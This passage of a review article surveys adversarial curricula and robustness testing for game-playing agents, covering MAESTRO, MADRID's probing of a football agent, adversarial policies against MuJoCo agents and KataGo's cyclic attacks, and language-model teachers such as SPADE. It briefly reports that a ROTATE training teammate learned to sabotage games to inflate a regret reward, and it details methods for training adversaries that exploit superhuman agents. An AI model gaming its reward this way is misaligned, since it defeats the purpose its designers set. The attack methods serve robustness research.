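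In LaserTag, MAESTRO's mazes became denser throughout training, while the grids first grew and then shrank. At first, large mazes were difficult because the student was still learning to find its way. Once better co-players joined the population, large mazes produced less regret, and MAESTRO moved to small, dense grids where the players meet sooner and more often. Robust PLR also favoured dense walls but shrank the grids less. In racing, MAESTRO chose tracks with more indentations while gradually making their curves less pronounced. Samvelyan and colleagues suggest that such tracks leave more room for the cars to compete.

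They also tested MAESTRO against specialists, each trained on a single level for the same number of updates. MAESTRO's students beat the specialists on average over four LaserTag levels and three Formula 1 tracks, although the students had never seen those levels. This is good evidence that varied training can be better than practice on the target level alone. But the specialists had trained against other opponents, so they could not look for weaknesses in MAESTRO's students.

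The same limitation applies to the tournaments. The test opponents were unfamiliar, but they came from the other training methods and used the same learning algorithm. For example, if all the methods produced agents that overlook an opponent approaching from behind, no tournament between them would reveal it. Neither the main experiments nor the appendix includes a fresh adversary, so it isn't known how exploitable MAESTRO's students are.

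The researchers could test this by slightly changing the specialist experiment so that the specialist trains on the target level against the frozen MAESTRO student instead of its usual opponents.

### Searching for a football agent's mistakes

In his thesis, Samvelyan follows MAESTRO with a method for examining trained agents. Samvelyan, Paglieri and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Agent Diagnostics for Robustness via Illuminated Diversity* (MADRID), apply it to TiZero, an agent for simulated 11-a-side football. TiZero had trained for 45 days, using self-play and a hand-designed sequence of tasks, and clearly outperformed earlier methods.

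A level here is a starting position for the ball and 20 players (the game controls the goalkeepers). MADRID looks for positions in which another policy, taking over one of the teams, would do better than TiZero. It uses 51 such *reference policies*, consisting of 48 earlier versions of TiZero and three simple bots supplied with the game. For a position $\theta$, a reference policy $\pi_R$ and TiZero's policy $\pi_T$, the estimated regret is

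$$V^\theta(\pi_R,\pi_T) - V^\theta(\pi_T,\pi_T),$$

where a goal counts as 1 and a conceded goal as −1. The second term corrects for the starting position. If the ball starts in front of an empty goal, both policies should score and the estimated regret is zero. If the reference policy always scores from a position where TiZero never does, and TiZero doesn't concede there, the regret is 1.

MADRID divides the pitch into 160 cells by ball location and stores the position with the highest estimated regret found for each combination of cell and reference policy. It repeatedly picks a stored position, moves the ball and players slightly, and keeps the new position if its estimated regret is higher. This resembles ACCEL's editing of levels, but the separate cells force the search to cover the whole pitch. Modifying stored positions worked better than drawing new random ones.

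On random positions, TiZero was slightly better than the reference policies on average. In about 90% of the positions that MADRID found, a nominally weaker policy did better than TiZero. The reference policies scored against TiZero about 70% of the time, in episodes of only 128 steps, compared with 3,000 for a full match.

In the recordings, TiZero passed to teammates who were clearly offside and sometimes shot into its own goal when not under pressure. Its players always sprinted and tried to block opponents instead of tackling them, so an opponent moving slowly with the ball could walk past three defenders and score. TiZero also shot from narrow angles when a better position was available, and was reluctant to pass to better-placed teammates, although even the simplest bot made such passes.

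The 70% scoring rate is a poor estimate of how often TiZero would concede in a normal match, because MADRID selected the positions for being difficult and some might never arise in play. The estimates also average only four repetitions of a game that involves chance, so the reported rates may be somewhat too high unless researchers replay the selected positions, as Rutherford and colleagues did.

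MADRID can also underestimate weaknesses, since none of its reference policies learned to exploit TiZero. It keeps these opponents fixed and searches for positions where TiZero plays badly, whereas training a new adversary means searching for an opponent that can exploit it. Samvelyan and colleagues leave retraining an agent on the mistakes MADRID finds to future work, so it isn't clear whether retraining would remove the weaknesses or just replace them with others.

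### Newer ways to produce opponents and partners

Some recent projects replace MAESTRO's past students with other kinds of opponent. In *Co-Evolving Complexity* (2025), the opponent and the level generator are the same agent, an attacker that creates challenges for a cooperating team of defenders in a game the researchers call "nearly zero-sum". *COvolve* (2026) uses language models to write the levels and the policies. It tests an equilibrium mixture of all the policies so far on several modified levels and keeps the level on which the mixture does worst, whereas MAESTRO trains a single policy throughout.

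Most of the other successors concern cooperation, where the student and its partner share a reward. *Automatic Curriculum Design for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* (You, Ha and colleagues, 2025) adapts MAESTRO to Overcooked, a game in which two cooks prepare soup together. It keeps the separate buffers but uses low return instead of regret, so the teacher picks the partner and kitchen with which the student scores worst.

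They trained on 6,000 generated kitchens and tested on five unseen ones, with three training runs per method. Their students did better than MAESTRO's in all five kitchens when paired with a program that imitates human players. When paired with 20 real participants, their students did better than the other methods' students in every kitchen except the hardest. When the researchers paired agents from different methods, MAESTRO and Robust PLR did worse than domain randomisation. MAESTRO's buffer also filled with easier kitchens as training went on.

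You et al. conclude that regret is unsuitable for cooperative games. But their version of MAESTRO estimated regret with positive value loss, which Rutherford et al. had found unreliable in a navigation task, so the problem may be the estimate rather than regret itself. Choosing pairs by low return also has the weakness of a maximin teacher. You et al. removed unsolvable kitchens in advance, but they acknowledge that their teacher can still choose pairs too difficult to learn from, and they suggest trying learnability instead.

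They also point out that a population of past selves "fails to train diverse strategies". This criticism applies equally to MAESTRO in competitive games. One response is to rely on varied levels, as *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (2025) does. It trains cooperating agents for 3 billion steps on randomly generated Overcooked kitchens, without selecting pairs.

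Another approach is to train new partners to expose the student's weaknesses. In *ROTATE*, Wang, Nativi and colleagues (2025) reward a new teammate for the student's regret, which is how much better the teammate's best partner would do with it than the student does. They found that this reward encourages sabotage. A teammate can cooperate perfectly with its best partner but ruin the game as soon as the student does anything that partner wouldn't do. The student's regret is then high, but the student learns little because nothing it does after that point can succeed.

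To discourage this, Wang and colleagues measure regret from every state that arises in training, not just from the start of the game, and add a reward for how well the best possible partner could do from those states. They tested this in a five-step game where both players earn a point by making the same choice, but either can end the game, which loses the team a point. With ordinary regret, the teammate was almost certain to end the game in more than a third of the 341 possible situations, while with ROTATE's reward the probability was close to zero in all of them.

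They then tested ROTATE on five Overcooked kitchens and a food-gathering game, with 9 to 13 unseen teammates per task. It had the highest average return on five of the six tasks. Higher weights on competence made the training teammates more cooperative, but students did best with unseen teammates when the weight was intermediate.

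## Go: testing defended agents with newly trained adversaries

In Go, researchers trained adversaries against a finished program that plays better than any human, then repeated the test after each attempt to repair the weaknesses they had found. Neither AlphaStar nor MAESTRO's students were tested this way. The method comes from earlier work on simulated robots.

### Winning by lying down

In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) attacked agents that other researchers had trained by self-play in MuJoCo. The agents played games in which a runner tries to get past a blocker, a kicker takes a penalty against a goalkeeper, or two humanoids or two four-legged "ants" sumo wrestle. They had trained for at least 680 million steps against older versions of their opponents.

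Gleave and colleagues froze each student and trained an adversary to beat it, using an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm. The adversary could play unlimited games against the student but had no access to the inside of its network. After 20 million steps, less than 3% of the student's training, the adversary stopped the runner in 86% of games, while the blocker that had trained with the runner stopped it in 47%. The adversary never stood up but lay on the ground in a contorted position, and the runner fell over without being touched.

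To find out why, the researchers hid the adversary from the runner by replacing its position in the runner's input with a fixed value. The runner then won 99% of games. When they hid a normal blocker instead, the blocker's win rate rose from 47% to 78%. So the adversary won by affecting what the runner observed, not by physically blocking it. Unfamiliarity alone doesn't explain the result, because opponents that moved at random or not at all won less than 1% of games against the runner.

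The method was less successful in sumo, where a player that falls over loses. The adversary learned to kneel in the centre of the ring. In 88% of games, one humanoid student fell while trying to tackle it, but against two others the adversary won less often than normal opponents did. The adversary also did poorly against the four-legged ants. Gleave and colleagues suggest that an attack is harder when the adversary controls fewer of the numbers in the student's input (15 for the ants and 24 for the humanoids). Four legs are also more stable than two, so comparing ants with humanoids doesn't isolate the cause.

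They then trained the runner further against the adversary, whose win rate fell from almost 90% to about 10%. The runner also forgot how to play against the normal blocker, although training against both opponents reduced this problem. But new adversaries trained against the retrained runners won at least as often as the first one had. These adversaries had to trip the runner by lying in its path, so retraining had apparently made the runner harder to confuse from a distance. Reddi and colleagues also tested QARL against newly trained adversaries, but did not repeat the cycle of attack and retraining.

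### An adversary for KataGo

These simulated athletes were not very good at their games, and a more capable agent might be more robust. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave et al., 2023) tested this idea on KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program.

KataGo learns by self-play. Its neural network proposes moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a tree search uses these outputs to examine possible continuations. The number of *visits* measures how much it searches before each move. Without search, the 2022 network that Wang and colleagues attacked was about as strong as a top-100 European player. They estimate that it was much stronger than the best humans with 4,096 visits.

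Their adversary played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves, since imitating KataGo would produce another ordinary Go player. In its tree search, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. A program training by self-play can use its own network for this, because its opponent is itself. The attackers could run KataGo's network on any position but had no access to its weights.

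This prediction took little compute but was imperfect, because it left out KataGo's own search. Wang and colleagues also tried simulating the search in full, which multiplies the adversary's compute by the number of visits KataGo uses. With the final adversary, the simpler prediction worked so well that the full simulation brought no improvement in the range they had enough compute to test.

The adversary started with a random network and would have lost nearly every game against the finished KataGo, so it needed a curriculum of its own. It first played an early version of KataGo without search, and moved on to a stronger version whenever its win rate passed a threshold. After reaching the newest network, it played against that network with increasing amounts of search.

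The first attack exploited the way Go games end. A game ends when both players pass, and under the computer rules that KataGo used, a player gets no points for an area that still contains enemy stones, even hopeless ones. The adversary left such stones in KataGo's area and waited for KataGo to pass. It was trained with 0.13% of the compute used to train KataGo, and it won 99.9% of games against KataGo without search. Wang and colleagues blocked the attack with a hand-written rule that stopped KataGo from passing too early, and the adversary then lost all 1,000 test games. They trained another adversary against the patched KataGo, and it found a more serious weakness.

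### The cyclic attack

In Go, players take turns placing stones on a grid. Connected stones form a group, and a player captures an enemy group by occupying every empty point next to it. A player can therefore lose a large group all at once if they don't notice that it is running out of adjacent empty points.

The adversary first gets KataGo to build a ring of connected stones around a small group of the adversary's. The small group has almost no room and can't escape, but the adversary surrounds the ring from outside. An amateur would see the danger and capture the small group, which breaks the encirclement, but KataGo plays elsewhere until the adversary fills the last empty point next to the ring and captures the entire ring. For most of the game, KataGo's network estimates its chance of winning at more than 99%, and this estimate often collapses only one move before the capture.

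The *cyclic adversary* used only 600 visits but won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo with 4,096 visits. More search helped KataGo, but even with ten million visits, which take over an hour per move on a good home computer, it lost 72% of 50 games.

The adversary is bad at Go in general and loses to amateurs, but it beats KataGo, which beats those same amateurs. This cycle is a problem for Czarnecki and colleagues' spinning-top picture, in which cycles become rare near the top skill levels.

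Without further training, the adversary also won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs it had never played. These rates are low, but the adversary's search still predicted KataGo's moves, which often differed from the moves its opponents played.

People transferred the attack much more successfully. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the research team, learned it by studying the adversary's games. He then won over 90% of his games against a highly ranked KataGo bot on a public server, without computer help. He also won after giving the bot nine free stones at the start, a lead that a human professional would practically never lose. Other players have used the attack against ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero, Sai and FineArt. The attack can't depend on a memorised sequence of moves, since a person can learn it and adapt it to a new opponent.

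### Measuring robustness by the cost of an attack

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences. Every practical Go program has some weakness, so they used three measures to tell serious weaknesses from obscure ones.

A program is *human-robust* if it doesn't lose games through blunders that a competent human would avoid. This is a low bar for a superhuman program, which only has to be as reliable as a competent human in the positions it plays worst.

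*Training-compute robustness* is the cost of the cheapest successful attack. For a student $\pi$, it can be written as

$$C_p(\pi) = \min_{\pi_{\text{adv}}} \left\{ \text{compute to train } \pi_{\text{adv}} \;:\; \Pr[\pi_{\text{adv}} \text{ beats } \pi] \ge 1-p \right\},$$

where the adversary may use no more compute per move than the student. If $p = 0.1$, for example, the adversary has to win at least 90% of games. When $p = 0.5$, the cost can't exceed the cost of training the student, because an attacker could train an equal player in the same way and win half the games. An experiment gives only an upper limit on $C_p$, since somebody may find a cheaper attack later.

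*Inference-compute robustness* is how quickly a student's results against an adversary improve as the student searches more. A natural baseline is how quickly its results improve against a copy of itself whose search stays fixed. If extra search helps much less against the adversary, the student isn't good at using search to correct the mistakes the adversary exploits.

Compute below is given in GPU-days, where one GPU-day is a day of computation on one Nvidia V100 graphics processor. The original cyclic adversary took 2,223 GPU-days to train. Wang and colleagues put this at 14% of the compute used to train KataGo and Tseng and colleagues at 10%, because the two papers estimate KataGo's training compute differently.

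### Practice on known attacks

In December 2022, KataGo's developers set 0.08% of its self-play games to start from hand-written positions in which a cyclic attack was already under way. The share later grew to a few tenths of a percent as Go players found more such positions. In this method, called *positional adversarial training*, the student plays from dangerous positions against itself and never plays against the adversary.

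The defense worked against the original adversary, which won none of 50 games against a May 2023 network with only 32 visits. But after another 1,155 GPU-days of training against defended networks, the adversary won 47% of games against the same network with 4,096 visits. It still used a cyclic attack, but in a slightly different form.

Tseng and colleagues then attacked newer networks. For one from December 2023, they started training from an early version of Wang and colleagues' adversary that had not yet discovered the cyclic attack, which left the new adversary freer to find a different one. It learned the *gift attack*, in which KataGo gives away two stones for no good reason, apparently to capture one back. Go forbids repeating an earlier board position, and the adversary arranges the board so that this rule prevents the recapture. A group of the adversary's stones that had looked dead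 then survives.

The gift adversary won 91% of games against the student at 512 visits, after training with 6% of the student's compute. The student was a strong opponent at this setting, since KataGo needs only about 64 visits to be superhuman. It should have been able to avoid the mistake, because its input marks the moves that the repetition rule forbids. More search helped a lot against this attack.

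Cyclic attacks remained more effective. In February 2024, KataGo's developer added positions from the gift attack and a newer cyclic attack to the training data. Tseng and colleagues then trained an adversary against a network from May 2024. The adversary won 56% of games at 65,536 visits by using a larger, more elongated ring.

Training this adversary took 9% as much compute as training the student, including the compute for the earlier adversaries it was built on. The final round of training took 293 GPU-days, or about 0.7% of the student's compute. An attacker who already had the earlier adversary could therefore overcome almost a year and a half of defensive training with little additional compute.

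### Nine rounds of attack and defence

KataGo's developers wanted to preserve its normal strength, so they used few adversarial positions. Tseng and colleagues prioritized robustness in *iterated adversarial training*, which alternates between training the student and training the adversary. They started with the 2022 network as the student and the original cyclic adversary. In each of nine rounds, the student played 18% of its games against a frozen copy of the latest adversary and the rest against itself. The adversary then trained against a frozen copy of the updated student.

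With at least 16 visits, each new student usually beat all the adversaries from earlier rounds. Its training data still contained games from those rounds, which probably helped it avoid the forgetting that occurs in self-play. But each student learned to beat only the attacks it had seen. The ninth adversary won 59% of games against the final student at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536 visits.

Three of the earlier adversaries did badly against the students they trained against, which made those students look robust. But the ninth adversary beat all of these students. Tseng and colleagues conclude that the three adversaries had got stuck in training, so a failed attack can be a misleading sign of progress.

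Because the ninth adversary had been part of the same contest from the beginning, Tseng and colleagues also ran a more independent test. They took the early adversary that had not yet found the cyclic attack and trained it directly against the final student. The new adversary won 81% of games at 512 visits, after training with less than 5% of the compute used for the student and the adversaries it had trained against. It too learned a cyclic attack. According to the project's page, *Iterated adversarial training*, it first leads the student to form pairs of stones that are normally efficient shapes, and later joins them into a large ring. A human can avoid the final loss by not filling the last empty point next to their own stones.

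The defence also reduced the student's ordinary strength. With 4,096 visits each, the original 2022 network won 66% of games against the final student.

### A different kind of network

All the programs known to be vulnerable probably used convolutional networks, which process the board by combining information from neighbouring points. KataGo's developer suggested that such a network may learn a local rule for judging whether a group is safe, and that the rule fails on larger groups.

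To test this explanation, Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program with a *vision transformer*, a network that can directly relate distant parts of the board. The program was weaker than KataGo because they used only 563 GPU-days to train it, but they estimate that it reached the level of top human players with 32,768 visits. It won two of three games against professionals.

The original cyclic adversary won 2.5% of games against the transformer at 512 visits without further training. After 409 more GPU-days of training, the adversary won 78% of games at 65,536 visits. The transformer also misjudged rings on boards as small as 11 × 11. Convolutions therefore can't be the only cause of the vulnerability, although a deeper transformer might still do better. Tseng and colleagues cite other work in which a hybrid of the two designs handled a set of cyclic positions better than a convolutional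 network but remained vulnerable.

The table gives the main results. Each adversary used 600 visits, and its compute includes any earlier adversary it was built on.

| Student | Adversary | Student's visits | Adversary's win rate | Adversary's compute as share of student's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022 | Original cyclic | 4,096 | 97% | 10% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% | 6% |
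| KataGo, December 2023 | New cyclic | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | New cyclic | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Larger ring | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| After nine rounds | Ninth adversary | 4,096 | 59% | 26% |
| After nine rounds | Ninth adversary | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| After nine rounds | Independent cyclic | 512 | 81% | 5% |
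| After nine rounds | Independent cyclic | 4,096 | 4% | 5% |
| Vision transformer | Retrained cyclic | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

The last percentage is so high because the transformer had little training and the adversary was built on an earlier adversary trained against KataGo. The 409 additional GPU-days were about 73% of the compute used to train the transformer.

### Why the defences failed

One possible explanation is that nine rounds weren't enough. The results at high search support this. At 4,096 visits, the original adversary had beaten undefended KataGo almost every time, while the independent adversary's win rate against the final student levelled off at 4%. The ninth adversary did better, but it took more than three times as much total compute as the original. Wang and colleagues likewise found that each gain in win rate took more compute against defended networks. More rounds might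 continue this trend, and training the students takes relatively little compute. In the nine rounds, finding the attacks took 18 times as much compute as defending against them.

At lower search, however, the defence helped very little. The independent adversary was winning over 60% of games at 256 visits after 500 GPU-days, sooner than the original adversary had learned to exploit the undefended network. Some of the extra compute used at high search is also due to training games taking longer when the student searches more.

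Another explanation is that the attacks were too similar. Each adversary in the nine rounds continued from the previous one, so the students trained against a single line of attacks. The adversaries that restarted from an early checkpoint found the gift attack and the unusual ring. AlphaStar's league also resets its exploiters to make their attacks more varied. Ordinary self-play is even less varied, because a student whose opponent never threatens rings gets little practice defending them. Tseng and colleagues suggest trying population methods such as PSRO, which might discover the cyclic attack automatically.

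But lack of variety can't easily explain why defended students kept losing to further cyclic attacks. The May 2024 network had trained on positions from several sources, including human players, and still lost to an attack with a larger ring. This suggests a third explanation, that the networks don't represent a ring in a way that generalises. The attacks differ in the size and place of the ring and in the stones inside it. A human would see these as minor variations on one problem with the same solution, but a student that had learned to handle one variation often failed on the next. Students seldom reached a 100% win rate even against the weak adversary they had just trained against.

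To study how KataGo's network handles rings, Wang and colleagues compared its activity on two positions that differed by a single stone, only one of which contained a ring. The clearest differences were in a few channels of one layer, and adversarial training had changed the same channels in a similar way. The training therefore seems to have affected how the network processes rings, but the comparison doesn't show whether the network learned a general rule or only corrected its response to familiar examples.

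The explanations can all be partly true, since a network that generalises badly needs more examples and more varied ones. To separate them, one could train students on increasing numbers of independently discovered attacks and measure how much training a new adversary needs to beat each student. If that amount rose steeply, more rounds and more variety might be enough. If it hardly changed, the problem would more likely lie in what the network learns from each attack.

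### More than a failure to reach equilibrium

It is unsurprising in principle that KataGo can lose, because perfect play in Go is far beyond any computer. Every program therefore deviates from equilibrium somewhere, and a perfect opponent could exploit that.

The cyclic adversary beats KataGo but loses to amateurs, which would be surprising if KataGo merely fell short of perfect play. The adversary also searches less than KataGo, and increasing its search beyond 600 visits didn't help. A human with modest experience can see the mistake it exploits and knows how to avoid it.

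Go players always know the full state of the game, so an optimal strategy doesn't need to be unpredictable. KataGo therefore doesn't lose because it is predictable, as a rock-paper-scissors player might. A student could defend its rings correctly every time without creating a weakness elsewhere.

Self-play may have settled in a *local equilibrium*, where neither copy gains from a small change in how it plays. Gleave and colleagues expected their method to work even then, because a new adversary starts from a random policy and can find strategies far from those the student is used to. A local equilibrium could explain why KataGo didn't discover the cyclic attack by itself. It explains the later failures less well, because the defended students had seen many such attacks and learned to beat them, but could not apply that experience to a slightly different ring.

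### KataGo in 2026

KataGo has improved since these tests. Its training site lists new, stronger networks from March and April 2026. *transformers are here better analysis for everyone*, a note from the Go analysis service AI Sensei, reports that KataGo has since released transformer-based networks, which misread complicated fights less often. Both developments concern general strength. The training site's ratings come from games between KataGo networks, so they wouldn't reveal a weakness that all of them share. Tseng and colleagues' experiment also gives a reason not to assume that a transformer removes the cyclic weakness.

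The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) reports that Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, also beat KataGo, winning an official match 2–1 in July 2026 after months of studying the program. He started each game with a two-stone advantage, and in the deciding game he focused on territory and avoided aggressive fighting. This was strong conventional play, and Shin said he couldn't be confident of beating KataGo consistently even with that advantage. Pelrine, by contrast, had used the cyclic attack to beat an earlier version that started with a nine-stone advantage.

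## Language models as teachers and players

In most of the earlier cases, a person decided what a level could contain, such as walls in a grid or control points on a race track, and the teacher chose the details. A language model can write a level as a program, so the same teacher can produce a word game, a physics puzzle or a simulated customer database. A language model can also be the student, since these tasks consist of reading and writing text.

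Studies of such teachers mostly measure zero-shot transfer, whereas the Go researchers tested whether a trained agent can withstand an opponent that adapts to it.

### SPADE: a hint instead of an antagonist

*SPADE* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses one language model, with the same weights, as both teacher and student. The teacher writes a complete environment in Python, which starts an episode, describes the task, and responds to each of the student's actions with an observation and a reward. A word-guessing game, for example, would pick a secret word, show which letters of each guess are right, and give a reward of 1 if the student finds the word within six turns.

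The model also writes a hint of a few sentences after reading the program. Its instructions ask for the key insight and forbid the exact answer. The student then attempts the environment 16 times with the hint and at least 16 times without it. If $\bar{r}_A(e \mid h)$ is its average score on environment $e$ with hint $h$, and $\bar{r}_A(e)$ is its average without the hint, the teacher's basic reward is the difference:

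$$r_D(e) = \bar{r}_A(e \mid h) - \bar{r}_A(e).$$

Three examples show what this rewards:

- The student scores 0.8 with the hint and 0.3 without it. The teacher earns 0.5, because the task is possible and the student can't yet do it reliably.
- The student scores 0.9 both times. The teacher earns nothing, because the student has mastered the task.
- The student scores 0.05 with the hint and 0 without it. The teacher earns only 0.05, because the task is close to impossible for this student.

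A teacher paid for the student's failures would earn 0.7, 0.1 and 1 for these environments, so it would choose the third.

In SPADE, the student with the hint replaces PAIRED's antagonist, so there is no second agent to train. A hint could also help the student with an unfamiliar kind of obstacle, where an antagonist would probably fail too. The student learns only from its attempts without the hint.

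Liu and colleagues prove that in an idealised version of this game, a student at any pure equilibrium does as well as its training method allows in every valid environment. The proof assumes that every hint raises the student to the best achievable score, which makes the hint gap equal to true regret. Real hints are less reliable. The proof also assumes that the student could learn to reach that score without hints.

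### When the hint gives the wrong estimate

Suppose the student scores 0.6 without help, but the hint makes it look for the wrong pattern and its score drops to 0.4. The estimated regret is then −0.2, although true regret can't be negative. SPADE counts negative estimates as zero, so this environment gets no more credit for regret than one the student has mastered. In the experiments, the average estimate was below zero for long stretches of training with the two smaller models and stayed positive only with the largest.

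A hint can also help too much. In one generated task, the hint nearly revealed which measurements to make and raised the student's average score from 0 to 1. The estimated regret was very high, but the student had nothing to learn from, because its training algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), compares each attempt with the average of the other attempts at the same task. If every attempt scores 0, none is better than the rest. The task's learnability score would be zero.

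The full training reward limits this problem by giving hint-based regret a weight of only 0.4. The other 0.6 rewards environments that the student wins 40–60% of the time without a hint, and this part falls linearly outside that range. The table shows the full reward for the three examples and the task with the revealing hint. Its values assume that scores are win rates and that a gap of 0.15, the scale used in training, is enough to earn the full 0.4.

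| Environment | With hint | Without hint | Hint-based regret | Full reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learnable | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.76 |
| Mastered | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Nearly impossible | 0.05 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.13 |
| Revealing hint | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.40 |

Chance adds further errors, because each average in the regret estimate comes from only 16 attempts. If the student wins half the time and the hint makes no difference, the gap will still exceed 0.15 in about 19% of cases, which could earn the teacher the full regret bonus.

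### What SPADE's students learned

Liu and colleagues trained three versions of the open-weight model Qwen3, with 4, 8 and 30 billion parameters. In the main experiment, the teacher wrote games for practising skills such as logical deduction and spatial reasoning. The researchers tested the student on eight benchmarks that it never trained on, covering competition mathematics, graduate-level science, programming and procedural puzzles.

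One comparison method used a fixed set of environments that the same model had written before training. The other, RLVE, used 400 hand-engineered environments with adaptive difficulty. The table gives average scores over the eight benchmarks.

| Training | 4 billion | 8 billion | 30 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.9 | 49.8 | 50.2 |
| Fixed generated environments | 39.9 | 51.0 | 51.4 |
| RLVE | 42.5 | 53.8 | 53.0 |
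| SPADE | 44.1 | 55.5 | 58.3 |

The gains were largest on the procedural puzzles, which most resemble the training games. The 30-billion-parameter model's score on mathematical puzzles rose from 45.0 to 63.3, while its two competition mathematics scores rose by only about one point each. Its score on science questions rose by 5.4 points, which is better evidence of transfer to a different kind of task.

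SPADE's lead over RLVE grew from under 2 points with the smaller models to 5.3 with the largest, partly because RLVE made the largest model worse at competition mathematics. The researchers chose which 30-billion-parameter SPADE checkpoint to report by its average score on these same eight benchmarks, so the reported score is probably somewhat too high.

In a second experiment, the teacher wrote environments in which the student had to use simulated software tools, such as a database it could search and update. The 30-billion-parameter model improved by 3.6 to 13.9 points on three tool-use benchmarks, and it improved most on the benchmark most similar to the generated environments.

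These benchmarks all use fixed task sets or question generators that don't adapt to the student, so they measure transfer. A new teacher trained against the finished student might still find simple environments where the student fails.

### What the reward and the other parts contributed

The teacher had two further sources of ideas. For each new environment it received a document from a collection of 15,000 texts on mathematics and science, and it could also build on past environments with high estimated regret. Liu and colleagues removed or replaced parts of the method and retrained the 30-billion model:

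| Variant | Average score |
|---|---|
| Full SPADE | 58.3 |
| Different teacher reward ("learning potential") | 55.9 |
| No documents | 53.5 |
| No memory of past environments | 53.2 |
| Fixed environments written by GPT-5.5 | 53.0 |
| No training at all | 50.2 |
| Teacher with neither training nor memory | 40.5 |

Without the documents, the teacher kept repeating games, and once wrote the same rotating-maze game 41 times in a row. PAIRED's teacher similarly converged on a narrow set of maze designs.

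The learning-potential reward measures how far the student's score on an environment differs from its recent average on the same skill. If that average is 0.5, an environment the student always solves earns the same reward as one it never solves. Even so, this reward produced about 70% of SPADE's gain, so much of the benefit doesn't depend on hints. The comparison doesn't isolate the hints' contribution, because SPADE's full reward also includes the bonus for a 40–60% win rate. A teacher trained on that bonus alone would show how much the hints add, but the reported variants don't include one.

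Other methods base the teacher's reward only on the student's success rate $s$. According to *CompassPlay* (September 2026), a common reward is $1-s$ for tasks that the student solves in some attempts but not all. If the student's true chance of success is $p$ and it makes 16 attempts, the teacher's expected reward is $(1-p)-(1-p)^{16}$. This is highest when $p$ is about 17%, so the rule favours harder tasks than learnability does. With more attempts per task, it favours even harder ones. *CompassPlay* instead aims to reward the teacher for how a task changes the student.

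### Dreaming in Code: a fixed model as the teacher

*Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* suggests that a language model may be able to teach well without special training if it has information about the student, although SPADE's teacher did badly when it had neither training nor memory. The paper's method, DiCode, uses Qwen3-235B as the teacher without changing its weights. The student is a separate, much smaller network that learns to play Craftax, a survival game in which players gather materials, make equipment and fight through underground floors.

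DiCode keeps an archive of levels and the student's success rate on each. To produce a new level, it works as follows:

1. Pick a level that the student solves at least half the time and whose existing variants, if any, it solves less than a quarter of the time. Among these, favour levels with high learnability.
2. Give the language model a description of that level and the student's recent results.
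3. Ask it to describe a new level, and then to write the code for it.
4. Run the code briefly to check that it works.

The code can change the map, the starting equipment, the rules of combat and the goal. For example, an early level provided nearby resources and ready-made workstations for making iron armour, and the teacher later wrote a variant without them. The student receives a large bonus for reaching each level's goal, because otherwise it tends to ignore the goal and collect the game's easier rewards.

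Eight students per method trained for two billion steps and were then tested on 1,024 unseen Craftax worlds. DiCode's students earned an average return of 48.6. The next best method, training on ordinary Craftax worlds with no curriculum, earned 41.6. Prioritized Level Replay and Sampling for Learnability did no better than that, probably because they could only choose between random maps and couldn't make the game's later stages easier to practise. DiCode's students made iron armour in 47% of episodes, compared with 15% for the best alternative. They defeated the gnome warrior, an underground enemy, in 15% of episodes, while the other methods' students never did.

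When the teacher received neither the student's results nor the description of an earlier level, the average return fell to 41.1, about the same as with no curriculum. It was 42.8 when the teacher could set goals but not change the levels. With a smaller language model of 30 billion parameters, the average return still reached 44.4.

All methods had the same number of game steps, but DiCode also used computation to run a very large language model. The test worlds were new, but they came from the same game as the ordinary levels that made up at least a fifth of the student's training. The study measures transfer to new worlds, where none of the enemies learn from the student's mistakes.

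### From Trainee to Trainer: choosing one's own next tasks

If a teacher needs to know the student's weaknesses, the student may be a good choice of teacher. *From Trainee to Trainer* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that plans routes for several agents on a grid. The agents must reach their goals without colliding or stepping into holes, and sometimes one has to wait for another to pass.

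After the first and second of three training rounds, the current model receives a summary of its failures by type and map size. It then chooses the settings for the next 4,000 training tasks: how many to draw from each map size, how many holes the maps contain, and how often an agent has to wait. Unlike the teachers in SPADE and DiCode, it can't write new rules. It also receives no reward for choosing well.

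Training used only two agents, while the tests used three, four or five. The table gives the percentage of test tasks for which the model produced a valid plan.

| Training | 3 agents | 4 agents | 5 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.8 | 3.4 | 1.4 |
| One random choice of settings | 40.4 | 26.7 | 15.1 |
| Untrained model chooses settings | 45.2 | 27.6 | 16.0 |
| Current model chooses settings | 51.7 | 33.1 | 18.7 |

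Practice with any of the settings produced most of the improvement, but the current model chose better settings than the untrained one. The untrained model first limited practice to maps of up to 6 × 6. The current model included every size, but only 5% of the tasks in its first design and 3% in its second used the hardest maps, on which it was learning little. Chen and colleagues conclude that learning to solve the tasks also made the model better at diagnosing its own weaknesses.

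The method is sensitive to the contents of its prompt. When the summary also described the training algorithm and its settings in detail, the three-agent result fell from 51.7% to 38.8%, slightly below the result for random settings. The researchers chose the prompt based on its results on the test tasks, which makes the final scores look better than they would on new tests.

They also report that the method beats larger models such as GPT-5.4 as designers, but the main tables appear to compare how well those models solve the puzzles. The tables include only one random choice of settings and no simple adaptive rule, such as practising most on map sizes where the model succeeds about half the time, so it is unclear how much a language model adds to this kind of choice. The tests show transfer from two agents to more, but all the agents follow one plan and none is an opponent.

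### SPIRAL: learning to reason by playing games

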